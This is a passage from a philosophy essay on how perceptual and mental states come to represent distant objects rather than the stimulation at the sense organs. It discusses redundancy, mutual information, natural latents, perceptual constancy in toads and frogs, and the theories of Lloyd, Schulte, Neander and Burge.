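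This shows that reliability can't be what makes several channels important for representation. They may still be important, because Lloyd also thinks that they help fix the content of r and make error possible. He would have trouble requiring reliability instead of several channels. Aizawa points out that he would then need to say why 75% reliability, for instance, is enough for representation and some lower figure is not. This problem seems less serious than Aizawa suggests, since "representation" could have a vague boundary, as many useful terms do. The beaver is a bigger problem for a reliability requirement, because its signal seems to be about danger even though it is usually wrong.

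### What r is about

Lloyd argues that the one-eyed Squint represents nothing, because its r is equally a sign of the sensor's firing, of a lamp in the former overlap and of a lamp farther off. Aizawa answers by adding a second sensor whose field covers all of the first one's. The new Squint has two channels and meets Lloyd's conditions, but it responds to lamps in the same places as the one-eyed version. If being unable to tell those places apart stops the one-eyed Squint from representing, it should stop the new one too.

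The example shows that the crossing of the fields, not the number of channels, narrows down the location. Lloyd could require the fields to overlap only in part, though he would be adding this just to deal with the example. It might be better to give up his verdict on the one-eyed Squint, since a state that can't distinguish a near lamp from a far one could still represent a lamp somewhere ahead. That content is vaguer than "in the overlap", but it is no closer to the sensor. Aizawa adds that the new Squint can't make the kind of mistake that two separate lamps cause. It can still be wrong, though, when both sensors misfire.

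A more serious problem is that r may not represent a lamp at all, since the light on its way to the sensors is also a common cause of their firing. Lloyd needs the lamp to be the most probable common cause given r. Aizawa says that light passing from the overlap to the sensors must be more probable, because a lamp can set off the sensors only through its light. The passage of light also seems to be a single event by Lloyd's linguistic tests. If so, r represents the light in transit.

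Whether light passing from the overlap is more probable than a lamp there depends on what counts as such light. If the light has to come from a lamp in the overlap, it can't be more probable than the lamp, and it might be slightly less probable, because both sensors could misfire while fog hides the lamp. If the light only has to travel through the overlap, it is more probable than a lamp there, because light from lamps farther off can cross the overlap on its way to the sensors. But two such lamps produce two beams, and Lloyd could say that two beams, like two lamps, are not a single event.

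Aizawa doesn't consider this reply, and it keeps the lamp as what r represents only by a small margin. When the light has to come from a lamp in the overlap, the two are almost equally probable, and Lloyd's rule makes r ambiguous if they tie. It would be strange if r were about a lamp only because fog and a double misfire occasionally coincide. The reply also depends heavily on the notion of a natural event, which Lloyd bases on how "a conceptual scheme" divides things into parts and wholes. He doesn't seem entitled to a conceptual scheme at this stage if the theory is meant to explain how physical states get content in the first place.

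Aizawa's objection is stronger in the case of a person with one working ear, who can describe a trumpet solo and reply to a greeting much as anybody else does. This person's internal states are clearly about trumpets and greetings, although the sound comes through only one ear, so Aizawa concludes that representation does not require several channels. Lloyd can reply that his conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. But then something else explains why this listener's state is about the trumpet, and the same explanation might well apply to people with two working ears.

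Lloyd might instead count the many nerve cells that respond to sound in the one ear as separate channels. Aizawa replies that they would converge on the vibration of the eardrum rather than on the trumpet. The vibration is a single event that all the nerve cells depend on, and it is more probable than the trumpet because a recording of a trumpet also makes the eardrum vibrate. The rule of highest probability therefore selects the vibration. Appealing to natural events, which helped with the two beams, does not help here.

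The comparison suggests that it matters where the channels separate. In the one-eared listener they separate only after the eardrum, so they all depend on a single proximal event. If a rat both sees and hears a snake, the light and the sound reach it by separate routes, and the nearest event on which both depend is something the snake does. Neither Lloyd nor Aizawa discusses this case, but it is probably the best one for Lloyd's theory, because two different senses serve his purpose better than two eyes. However, an and-gate that gave the rat's representation distal content would also make the rat ignore every silent snake.

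Even then, it would remain unclear how r represents the snake. Given r, a physical object is more likely to be present than a snake, because every snake is a physical object. Aizawa makes this point about birds and fears that, on Lloyd's theory, every representation would be about something extremely general.

Counting only specific kinds of cause creates the opposite problem. Suppose Squint eats cardinals, and males set off its sensors more often than females because they are more brightly coloured. Suppose also that large birds at close range set off the sensors most often. The most probable cause of r might then be a large male cardinal two feet away. If r represents that, Squint makes a mistake each time it catches a female, even though females feed it too. Lloyd needs a way to choose among probable causes that avoids both problems and still determines how far away the represented event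 is. This objection seems sound, and more channels would not help, because two sensors can be as biased towards large males as one.

### Adding a function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Lloyd's theory with the "more purely causal" ones, in contrast to teleosemantics. But Lloyd's story about Squint's ancestors already contains the material for a theory of functions, since Squint's mechanism exists because it got its owners to light in earlier generations. Lloyd could make a history like this a fourth condition. His theory would then depend on the past, but it could still allow innate representations, which Dretske had to reject.

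Ordinary dominoes would then represent nothing, though someone could still give them a purpose by setting them up as an alarm. Female cardinals would also no longer count as mistakes if cardinals of both sexes fed Squint's ancestors. The surgery example would be much less persuasive, because an injured Squint could keep a mechanism with the right history, whether it had one channel or two.

Appealing to function alone does not rule out the light in transit as what Squint represents, because Squint's ancestors could respond to lamps only by responding to the light that reached their sensors. Garson gives the same reason in the case of the toad.

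How Squint uses r might settle the matter. Anderson thinks that what an animal does with a state should determine what the state is about, and gives the example of an imaginary frog whose brain reacts differently to moths and gnats. The frog uses only the part of each reaction that gives the insect's position, so Anderson says that both reactions represent "gnat or moth" at best. On Lloyd's theory they could have different contents, since each has some effect.

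Anderson doesn't apply this to Squint, but it applies fairly naturally. Squint uses r to drive forward, which gets it to a light only if there is a lamp ahead. That is a good reason to say that r is about the lamp and not about the light already at the sensors. But it is just as good a reason to say the same of Squint's one-eyed ancestors, which also drove forward and also needed a lamp ahead. The second sensor would still help by narrowing down where the lamp is and preventing false starts, but r would have been about lamps without it.

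## What probability alone can settle

Lloyd's rule of highest probability and the invented figures for Dretske's kangaroo rat both rank conditions by how probable they are given the state, which can mislead when a condition is common anyway. If the sun shines on 99 days in 100, and a certain phone's ringing has nothing to do with the weather, the sun also shines on about 99 in 100 of the days when the phone rings. To find out whether redundancy makes the distal condition the best-correlated one, we need a measure that discounts such coincidences.

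Mutual information is such a measure. It is the average amount by which learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an internal state R and a condition D, the formula is:

I(R; D) = Σ Pr(r, d) × log₂ [ Pr(r, d) / (Pr(r) × Pr(d)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of values, such as "R on, D absent". For each combination, the fraction in brackets is how often it occurs divided by how often it would occur if R and D were unrelated. The result, in bits, is 0 for unrelated things like the phone and the sun, and 1 for two things that each occur half the time and always occur together.

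### Three sensors and a vote

Suppose D is present half the time. Each of three sensors matches D (on when D is present, off when it is absent) 90% of the time. Their errors are independent given D, meaning that once D is fixed, a mistake by one sensor doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. R is on when at least two sensors are on.

R matches D when at least two of the three sensors are right, which happens 97.2% of the time (0.729 for all three plus 0.243 for exactly two). It matches the first sensor less often. When that sensor is right, R agrees with it unless both of the others are wrong. When it is wrong, R agrees with it only if at least one of the others is wrong too. The probability that R matches the first sensor is therefore 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.91.

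R and D are both on 48.6% of the time and both off 48.6% of the time, which together make up the 97.2%. Each kind of mismatch occurs 1.4% of the time. If R and D were unrelated, each of the four combinations would occur 25% of the time. The mutual information between them is therefore 0.972 × log₂(0.486/0.25) + 0.028 × log₂(0.014/0.25), or about 0.82 bits. The same calculation gives 0.56 bits for R and any one sensor.

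With a single sensor and no vote, R copies the sensor, so it shares 1.00 bits with the sensor and only 0.53 with D. Adding redundancy reverses the order, and R then shares much more information with D than with any one proximal condition.

But R also shares a full 1.00 bits with the pattern of all three sensors taken together, because anyone who knows the pattern can work out R exactly. D can't overtake the pattern, however many sensors there are. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose D affects R only by way of some intermediate condition P, so that once P is fixed, D makes no further difference to R. Then R shares at least as much information with P as with D. The proof is short:

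1. The information that R shares with D and P together equals what it shares with P, plus whatever D adds once P is known.
2. D adds nothing once P is known, so the total is just I(R; P).
3. The same total also equals I(R; D) plus whatever P adds once D is known, and that amount can't be negative.
4. So I(R; P) is at least as large as I(R; D).

The theorem doesn't apply to a single sensor, because a single sensor doesn't meet its condition. When the first sensor is on, R is on 99% of the time if D is present but only 19% of the time if D is absent, because D still makes a difference to R through the other two sensors. Once all three sensors are fixed, D makes no further difference to R.

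The winning pattern matches R perfectly, but it is a list of alternatives: "all on, or all but the first, or all but the second, or all but the third". No single arrangement of the sensors matches R as well as D does. "All three on", the arrangement most often found with R, shares only about 0.53 bits with it. In Dretske's account, learning was supposed to get rid of this list.

### Errors that go together

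Now suppose each sensor is still right 90% of the time, but all the errors come from one fault that flips the three sensors together. The sensors then always agree, so the vote changes nothing. R matches D 90% of the time and matches every sensor 100% of the time, just as it would with one sensor, no matter how many sensors share the fault.

Most real cases probably lie between the extremes. Suppose a common fault flips all three sensors 5% of the time, and each sensor also makes enough independent errors to lower its accuracy to 90%. About half of each sensor's errors are then shared, and D does slightly worse than the individual sensors.

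| Set-up (each sensor 90% accurate) | R and D | R and any one sensor | R and the whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.53 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Three sensors, independent errors | 0.82 bits | 0.56 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Three sensors, about half the errors shared | 0.68 bits | 0.70 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Three sensors, all errors shared | 0.53 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |

So we learn very little by counting channels. D's lead comes from the independence of the errors, and the errors of two eyes looking through the same fog may be less independent than those of an eye and an ear. Engineers call this problem common-cause failure, for instance when several sensors share a power supply.

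### Reading content off the correlations

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed that a representation represents whatever it correlates with most strongly, much as neuroscientists label a cell by the stimulus that excites it most. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Marius Usher proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. The object that causes it on a given occasion may not belong to that class, so the theory allows for error.

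Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, reduce the theory to two conditions. A state R represents S if:

1. R is more probable given S than given any other candidate.
2. S is more probable given R than given any other internal state.

If dogs cause a brain state more reliably than wolves or fat cats do, that state meets the first condition for representing dogs. A state that responds to all mammals fails the second condition, so it doesn't also represent dogs. A dog is less likely to be present when the mammal state occurs than when the dog state does.

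The first condition has an advantage over Lloyd's rule. Usher (2004) points out in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* that it still works for a nervous animal that raises many false alarms. Suppose danger is present on 10 occasions in 1,000, and the alarm state occurs on 9 of those and on 99 of the 990 safe ones. Danger is then present only about 8% of the times the alarm occurs, which is the same problem Millikan's beavers raised for Lloyd's rule. But the alarm is nine times as probable given danger as given safety, so under the first condition it can still represent danger.

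Usher doesn't discuss the three-sensor device, but the first condition is easy to apply to it. R is on 97.2% of the time when D is present and 91% of the time when a given sensor is on, so D again beats each sensor. But when the first two sensors are both on, R is on 100% of the time. The same is true of the other pairs, so the pairs tie and no candidate satisfies the condition. Usher could reply that only classes of objects are candidates and that a pair of active sensors is not an object. That may be reasonable, but then the restriction on candidates, rather than the probabilities, excludes the sensors.

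Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, first proposes that a neural state refers to the causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence, measured by mutual information. He then notes that this leads to "a kind of solipsism", because the highest dependence is probably with another nearby neural state. So he adds that the referent must be something that "does not fall under the computational description" of the nervous system.

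This restriction excludes the thalamus but not the light arriving at the eye. If fog and echoes cause the errors, the pattern of light and sound reaching an animal still shares more with R than D does. Artiga and Sebastián add that the restriction excludes too much, since some brain states seem to represent other states of the brain or body. They also suspect that it is circular, because many people define computation in terms of representation.

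Their own example of the distance problem is a brain area that responds to faces. Activity there normally depends more closely on earlier visual activity than on faces, and "face-looking thing" fits it at least as well as "face". They also argue that the theories handle error badly. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and a predator that avoids both is presumably making a mistake about the droneflies. If the predator's state is equally probable given either insect, Usher's first condition doesn't favour the bee. If bees evolve to look less like typical bees, the condition favours the dronefly.

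Artiga and Sebastián also object that these theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a predator represents. This objection seems to me weaker than the one about evolving bees, at least against Usher's first condition, because the probability of the state given a bee needn't change when bees become rarer.

Another of their objections concerns redundancy. Suppose one network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both follow a ball that passes behind a screen. Under Usher's second condition, only the better predictor can represent the ball's path, even though each network can guide behaviour if the other fails. In the three-sensor device, the same condition means that R can represent D but the sensors can't, which fits the view that channels have to converge.

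Robert Rupert, who defends a related theory for natural kinds such as gold or tigers, would allow a state to have several referents when their scores are roughly equal. One could relax Usher's second condition in the same way to let several states share a referent. Artiga and Sebastián reply that rough equality can't distinguish an ambiguous state from one that regularly misrepresents, as when an animal mistakes droneflies for bees.

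### The hard problem

These might be faults in particular formulas. Roche and Sober tested whether a better formula would help, with mostly discouraging results. They examined eight rules that assign content using only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of those rules. One test was whether a rule could ever select the dog over "dog or distant fox", and the other was whether it could ever select the dog over the retinal state. To pass a test, a rule had to give the right answer for just one possible set of probabilities. Roche and Sober call the task of passing both tests the hard problem, and no rule passed both.

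Comparing two of the rules shows why. One selects the condition that is most probable given the state, as Lloyd's does. It can select the dog over the retinal state, but without Lloyd's ban on lists it always selects "dog or fox" over "dog". The other rule selects the condition given which the state is most probable. The probability of the state given "dog or fox" is a weighted average of its probability given each animal, so this rule selects whichever animal produces the state more reliably over the list. But a dog can produce the state only by way of the retina, and doesn't always do so, so the rule always selects the retinal state over the dog.

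The correlation coefficient and mutual information fail at the retina in the same way as these rules. Roche and Sober prove this for mutual information using the data-processing inequality.

Their proofs assume a single chain in which the dog has no further influence once the retinal state is fixed. Redundancy breaks this assumption for each sensor alone, so it offers a way around the result as stated. A referee similarly suggested to them that if dogs produce different retinal states on different occasions, a dog may be more probable given the belief than any one of those states is. They reply in a note that the rule still fails on "dog or fox", and that the list of all the retinal states may be more probable than the dog. The three-sensor device supports their reply, because fixing the whole pattern restores their assumption.

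Roche and Sober did find one rule that can pass both tests, but they don't recommend it. The rule takes the square of a condition's probability given the state, subtracts the square of its probability without the state, and selects the condition with the largest difference. Nobody has a reason for squaring the probabilities, and the rule fails once both the dog and the fox make the belief more likely, as they usually would. It also fails with the three sensors, where it selects "at least two sensors on", which scores 0.75, over D, which scores about 0.69.

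### Natural latents

A more recent piece of mathematics makes redundancy part of a formal definition. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents who make the same predictions must also share a concept. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Two models can agree on every observation and still use quite different latents. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

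- **Mediation.** The observations are independent of one another given the latent.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation is enough by itself to determine the latent, at least approximately.

One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in any corner of the box can measure it, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions of the molecules in one corner provide no further information about those in another.

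It can be proved that if one agent's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that mediates between the same observations in another agent's model, and that no weaker condition guarantees this. The second agent could use either observation as its latent, since each trivially accounts for any connection between the two. A latent that can be translated from either choice must therefore be recoverable from each observation alone.

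Wentworth and Lorell don't apply this to the distality problem, but one can try it on the sensors. If the sensors' errors are independent, D meets the mediation condition exactly. It doesn't meet the redundancy condition, because a single sensor leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about D. If each "observation" is instead a batch of nine such sensors, one batch leaves only about 0.005 bits, and D is very nearly a natural latent.

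Unlike mutual information, this result gives a principled reason to set aside the full pattern of all eighteen sensors. That pattern shares at least as much information with R as D does, but it isn't a natural latent, because nobody can work out the errors in one batch from the other.

It can't rule out a summary, such as "most of the first batch are on", because that summary is also very nearly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, exactly or approximately, so the theory treats D and the summary as almost the same variable. In the exact case, the latent must be a function of each observation, so some feature of what happens at each sensor matches D perfectly. D then has no statistical advantage over the individual sensors.

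If the sensors always err together, their common reading is an exact natural latent and D is not one at all. Under the theory, the natural latent is whatever the observations have in common, wherever it lies on the causal chain.

A natural latent doesn't always exist, and whether one does depends on how the agents divide their data into observations. One reply in the discussion of *Natural Latents The Math*, an earlier post on the subject, suggests dividing the data by space and time, since an agent's sensors each occupy some place. A comment on the online version of *Natural Latents* raises another limit, which is that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

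### Ways to exclude the pattern

If probability can't select D over the pattern of sensors, something else has to. The proposals fall under naturalness, learning and function.

A theory might require contents to be reasonably natural. Lloyd's did this with events, and Schulte's theory of constancy does it too, though Garson considers Schulte's condition ad hoc. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds would have the same effect. Artiga and Sebastián answer that if light and neural states are natural kinds, the restriction doesn't exclude them, and if they aren't, nobody could represent them, which seems false. Eliasmith prefers to attribute contents that the sciences already use, so that a population of neurons represents an object's position and not its position squared. Extending this preference to distance would count against a long list of sights, sounds and smells. It would count less clearly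 against "at least two of these three sensors are on", which an engineer might well use.

Learning can weaken the link between R and a fixed pattern, but replacing every sensor once is not enough to make D the better match. Suppose the device replaces all three sensors halfway through its life. If the original three kept running, their majority would match R 100% of the time in the first half and 94.6% in the second. The average is 97.3%, slightly above D's 97.2%. With two complete replacements at equal intervals, the original majority's average falls to 96.4%, below D's. Even then, "most of the sensors now in use are on" matches R all the time, just as "a recruited stimulus is present" always fitted the learning rat.

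Function could make D the content of R even though R correlates better with something nearer. Artiga and Sebastián favour this approach but acknowledge that if content regularly goes against the strongest correlation, it is unclear what correlation contributes. Dan Ryder's theory in *Neurosemantics* gives correlation a definite role. The cortex, on this theory, has the biological function of building models of the world, and each cell has the function of corresponding to the source of the correlations that tuned it. Usher objects that the biological function is superfluous. The same cell could have become tuned to another kind of thing and would have predicted just as well, so its actual interactions with one kind must fix what it represents.

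Usher may be right that evolution doesn't choose between cats and dogs for a particular cell. But Ryder's appeal to a source, unlike Usher's probabilities, gives a reason for choosing between the cat and the pattern of stimulation. The cat explains why certain sights and sounds go together, whereas the pattern is only the fact that they do. This reason weakens as the channels become less independent. For Aizawa's one-eared listener, the vibration of the eardrum is as much a source of the correlations as the trumpet is.

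## Perceptual constancy as redundancy within one sense

Several routes can lead to one internal state even when an animal uses only one eye. An object 1 cm high fills about 2 degrees of a toad's field of view from 29 cm away and about 32 degrees from less than 2 cm away, so the two images on the retina are very different. If both produce the same response in the brain, the toad in effect has a different channel for each distance within a single sense.

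This is the perceptual constancy that Dretske relied on in 1981. White paper looks white in both daylight and a dim room, although in the dim room it may send less light to the eye than grey paper does in the sun. A square table still looks square as someone walks round it, and music from a loudspeaker doesn't seem to get quieter when the listener steps back. A constancy mechanism is the process that keeps the response stable.

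Constancy might also help explain how innate perceptual systems represent things, where Dretske's appeal to learning does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement for content, which reopened the question of how such systems can represent distant things. After metamorphosis, toads pick out worm-like objects without ever having caught prey, so an explanation of what their cells represent should not depend on what each toad has learned.

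### Real size and visual angle

A toad can't tell what is in front of it from the angle alone, because an object 5 cm high also fills 2 degrees if it is 1.4 metres away. Early researchers nevertheless thought that feeding in frogs depended almost solely on retinal cells that respond to small dark moving spots, which they nicknamed "bug detectors". Work by David Ingle and others from 1968 on changed this view. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote a summary of this work, which found that frogs usually ignored a small spot on the retina if a large, distant object caused it, but did respond to a large spot if a small, nearby object caused it.

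Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, describes similar work on the common toad. The experimenters moved black shapes in a circle around a toad, against a white background, and counted how often it turned towards the shapes. A stripe attracted the toads when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but not when it moved crosswise.

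Recordings from freely moving toads then linked this behaviour to the T5(2) cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain. When the worm-like stripe entered a cell's part of the visual field, the cell fired faster and faster, and the toad turned towards the stripe shortly after the firing peaked. When the stripe moved crosswise, the cell fired once or twice and the toad sat still. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells makes a toad try to catch prey when there is none.

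To test for constancy, the experimenters moved a square around the toad and varied the square's size and distance. The responses of cells in the retina depended on the square's visual angle, while those of cells in the tectum depended on its real size, "within limits". In toads paralysed by a drug, the responses of both groups depended on visual angle. Ewert lists several cues to distance that need only one eye, including the focusing of the lens and the way images shift as the animal moves. A paralysed toad may lack some of these cues.

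The experiments support the claim that many different retinal images can produce the same response, though perhaps not over the whole range of 2 to 32 degrees in Schulte's example. According to Ewert, a T5 cell responds to a part of the visual field about 25 degrees across, so an image 32 degrees high would extend beyond it. The philosophical argument would work just as well with a narrower range.

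Constancy mechanisms also make characteristic mistakes. A frog snaps at prey within a certain distance and only turns towards prey farther off, so its behaviour shows roughly how far away it takes the prey to be. *Frogs use retinal elevation as a cue to distance* describes an experiment that raised frogs' eyes higher above the ground than usual. The frogs snapped short of their prey, as if they relied on how low the prey appeared and on a fixed eye height of about 3 cm. If a frog's eyes are 6 cm above the ground, prey 12 cm away appears as far below the horizon as prey 6 cm away would from the normal height. A frog that used only this cue would therefore aim at half the true distance, though real frogs use others too.

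Knowing how far away something is doesn't guarantee size constancy. Nityananda et al. (2015) showed praying mantises virtual prey in a miniature 3D cinema, varying both the prey's visual angle and the distance implied by the difference between the two eyes' images. The mantises struck most often when the implied distance was 2.5 cm, so they used this cue. But the study found no evidence that they combined it with visual angle to prefer prey of a particular real size.

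### Burge's thesis

Tyler Burge gives constancy a larger role than Dretske did. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he holds that constancies are "necessary as well as sufficient for perceptual objectification and perceptual representation". Objectification, for him, means separating how things are in the surroundings from what is happening at the perceiver's sense organs.

Burge begins by criticizing teleosemantics. A fast but inaccurate sense can serve an animal better than a slow and accurate one, so a sensory state can be inaccurate and still do its job, or fail at its job despite being accurate. Burge concludes that a failure of function is not the same as a misrepresentation. According to Adams and Maher, he accepts that perceptual representations have the function of indicating something, but thinks they need a further feature before they can be accurate or inaccurate.

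Burge finds this feature in how perception handles incomplete evidence. Any image on the retina could have come from many scenes. A square table seen from a chair produces a lopsided image, and so could a lopsided table seen from above. Constancy mechanisms respond to only one of the possible scenes, usually the one most likely in the animal's normal surroundings. Burge calls the regularities that govern this selection "formation principles". The frog's fixed eye height would be an example, though Burge doesn't use it. The frog's visual system works in a way that gives the right distance when its eyes are 3 cm up, without the frog knowing this height or reasoning from it.

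The response follows the table and not the changing image, so Burge thinks it has veridicality conditions, the conditions under which it is accurate. The response is inaccurate when an unusual scene produces the image. The frogs that snapped short fit this description well, because every part of their visual system may have been working normally.

*Perceptual representations* (Schulte, 2015) accepts that constancy separates perception from simpler responses but rejects Burge's case against explaining representation by biological function. It combines constancy with a teleosemantic theory and argues that Burge's own position may be incoherent.

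### Neander's asymmetry and the potassium insect

In Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the system producing it has the function of responding to. To find out which of an object's properties a system responds to, Neander imagines other objects that have only some of them. Cardboard with the right shape and movement would set off the toad's cells even though it isn't food, and food with the wrong shape would not set them off. The cells therefore respond to the worm because it is small and elongated and moves lengthwise.

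This test compares two properties of one thing, so it can't decide between the worm and the retinal image. To decide between them, Neander needs the asymmetry between means and end, which Garson explains in terms of information. The retinal image carries information about the worm, but not vice versa. When two candidates for the content are related in this way, the content is the one that the other carries information about. The rule therefore selects the worm, which is farther out along the causal chain than the retinal image.

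Schulte objects that Neander's rule can make the represented content too distant. Suppose a kind of insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads, which need potassium, have therefore evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. The red colour carries information about the potassium but not the reverse, so by Neander's rule the toad's cells represent potassium-rich food. But Neander holds that perceptual states represent the visible surfaces of things and not their hidden properties, so she would have to change the rule or give up that view.

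Because the potassium causes the colour, Neander can't just say that the toads were never sensitive to the potassium. She might try her other test on the insect. A red insect without potassium would set off the cells, and a potassium-rich insect that stayed brown would not, so the cells seem to respond to the red. Schulte could answer that the insect's high potassium content is a separate, earlier link in the chain, and that the asymmetry applies to it. The example may therefore be less damaging than it looks, but it shows that a rule for moving content outwards also needs a stopping point.

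### Schulte's three conditions

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, keeps the core of Neander's theory and replaces the asymmetry. A normal cause, in this theory, is a cause of the kind that was operating when natural selection favoured the perceptual system. The content of a perceptual state has to meet three conditions:

1. **Always present.** It is a normal cause that was there in every normal case. A constancy mechanism makes sure that no single pattern of stimulation meets this condition.
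2. **Most natural.** Of the causes that remain, it is the most natural, by which Schulte means the least like a list of alternatives.
3. **Most immediate.** If several equally natural causes remain, it is the one closest to the perceptual state in the causal chain.

The potassium insect shows what each condition is for, if we add that the toads have size constancy.

| Candidate for the content | Always present? | Natural? | Most immediate of those left? |
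|---|---|---|---|
| A retinal image 2 degrees high | no | | |
| One or another of a long list of retinal images | yes | no | |
| A small red thing | yes | yes | yes |
| A potassium-rich snack | yes | yes | no |

The naturalness condition has to come before the immediacy condition. Otherwise the list of retinal images would satisfy immediacy instead of the insect, because the list is closer to the toad's cells.

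### A special case of Dretske's theory?

Garson thinks Schulte has narrowed Dretske's argument without giving a reason. Both rule out each single stimulus as what is represented, and they do so in the same way, but Dretske allowed for several senses, while the standard examples of constancy each involve only one. Garson compares this to taking an argument that knowledge requires true belief and concluding from it that knowledge requires justified true belief. The extra requirement may be correct, but it needs its own argument.

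Schulte could say that he only set out to explain perception. Garson anticipates this and replies that a more general theory is better, other things being equal, because it may show what apparently different cases have in common. His reply seems right about the argument from many stimuli to one state. But it doesn't follow that Dretske's whole theory is more general, since his way of getting rid of the list applies only to animals that learn new signs.

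The toad is a difficult case for both of them. Ewert reports that hand-fed toads lose some of their preference for worm-like shapes, and that the preference returns if a particular part of the forebrain is disabled. His working hypothesis is that the learning makes prey-catching cells in the tectum more responsive. This gives Garson some evidence that learning can affect cells like T5(2). But the increased response extends to things that aren't prey, even those that resemble predators, so the toad may just have become less selective rather than learned a new sign of worms.

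Garson finds the naturalness condition plausible but ad hoc, because Schulte stipulates it to get rid of the list rather than deriving it from something deeper. Schulte can reply that lists are a problem for almost every theory of content, including those that have nothing to do with distance, and that a condition that solves the problem for all these theories is less ad hoc than one invented for the retina. He would still need to explain what makes one cause more natural than another.

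Garson's remaining criticism concerns immediacy. In the insect example, everybody agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and the question is which of the insect's properties the state represents. Garson says that this isn't the distality problem. That may be true of the insect, but immediacy also matters in other cases. Suppose worms come to the surface only after rain. Rain is then a cause in every normal case, it is no more like a list than a worm is, and it is not a property of the worm. A theory without something like the immediacy condition would have trouble explaining why the toad's cells don't represent rain.

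### A condition at the eye that is always present

The requirement of constant presence concerns a lineage's past, so it can't resolve the case where the lineage's surroundings only ever supplied one kind of stimulus. Balthazar treats that case as a minor objection, and it probably doesn't affect real toads, whose ancestors must have met worms at many distances.

His main objection is that some condition at the eye is always present even when the constancy mechanism operates. He illustrates this with a simplified model of colour vision. Two surfaces fill an observer's field of view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B is grey and reflects half. The light that reaches the eye from each surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. The observer's visual system can't measure those two quantities separately, so it treats the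 brightest region as white and judges the others in proportion.

| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A looks white, B mid-grey |
| Half as bright | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A looks white, B mid-grey |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B looks white, A light grey |

The rule gives constancy when the light dims evenly, and an illusion when it falls unevenly. Whenever the observer correctly sees white, the light reaching the eye from that region is the brightest in view, although its amount varies. The observer's ancestors would have survived by responding to this condition as much as by responding to white surfaces. Balthazar argues that realistic models of colour constancy work similarly, using a more complicated feature of the incoming light in place of the brightest region.

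The naturalness condition does not obviously exclude "the brightest region in view", since that is not a list. Schulte could say that it is less natural than whiteness because it is a relation between regions. Balthazar answers that some relations, such as distance, are as natural as anything, and that the colour of a surface also depends on relations. In one of his examples, a material absorbs light of 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts (a unit of energy) because its electrons can move up by exactly those amounts, so its colour depends on the gaps between energy levels. Schulte could instead appeal to the surface's overall tendency to reflect light, but Balthazar replies that many microscopic structures can produce the same tendency, which makes it look rather like a list.

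If the condition at the eye really is as natural as the surface colour, the result is worse for Schulte than Balthazar's conclusion that the content is indeterminate, because immediacy would then favour the condition at the eye.

The chemistry of colour has no obvious counterpart in the toad, since a height of 1 cm seems a natural property, but Balthazar's point about the eye also applies to the toad. An object's height is twice its distance multiplied by the tangent of half its visual angle. If a toad judged distance only by the setting of its lens, then whenever it correctly detected an object 1 cm high, the size of the image and the setting of the lens would be in the proportion that corresponds to that height. A single formula describes this condition, no matter how many images satisfy it.

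Schulte has a reply here that he might not have with the two surfaces. A toad has several cues to distance, and if it can use different cues on different occasions, each needs its own formula. The condition at the sense organs then becomes a list again, and each cue makes the list longer. So redundancy among the cues makes the naturalness condition more effective, whereas a constancy mechanism with a single rule may leave the distality problem unsolved.

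### Does distance create correctness?

Adams and Maher draw on Haugeland to argue that constancy could not produce representation even if it did fix a distant target. They reconstruct Burge's reasoning as follows:

1. A state with the function of indicating something distal belongs to a system that can separate what depends on the perceiver from what does not.
2. Separating these is like distinguishing appearance from reality.
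3. A system that can distinguish appearance from reality has states that can be accurate or inaccurate.
4. Constancy mechanisms produce states with the function of indicating something distal.
5. So the states they produce can be accurate or inaccurate.

They reject the second step. The image on the retina is as real as the table. It isn't an appearance, because an appearance presents things as being a certain way, and Burge himself agrees that retinal images represent nothing. So a system that responds to the table and not to the image has separated two real things.

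Shivering has the function of indicating that a mammal's core temperature has dropped, but it can occur when the temperature hasn't dropped. Burge counts shivering as a mere response because what it indicates lies inside the body. Adams and Maher ask why distance should matter, since both shivering and seeing can fail to indicate what they are supposed to.

Burge might answer that representation depends on the response staying the same while the stimulation varies, rather than on distance. Adams and Maher reply with the example of a sphere, which has the same outline from every side. If variation were essential, seeing a cube would involve representation and seeing a sphere would not, which is hard to believe. They don't claim that the example is decisive, and the constancy theorist can answer it fairly easily. The image of a sphere still grows as it approaches and changes with the lighting.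 More importantly, the same mechanism also handles cubes, and a mechanism can have a general ability that a particular object doesn't test.

A constancy theorist still has to explain why a many-to-one mechanism should have states that can be wrong. Schulte probably has the best answer available. He uses function to explain how a state can be wrong, and constancy to help explain why it is about the worm and not the retina. On this view, shivering may well be able to misrepresent the body's temperature. Some further condition may exclude it, but that condition would not be its closeness to the body. Burge can't accept this answer as it stands, because he denies that a failure of function amounts to inaccuracy. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for his thesis that constancy is sufficient than for Schulte's theory of content.

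### Correcting one's own mistakes

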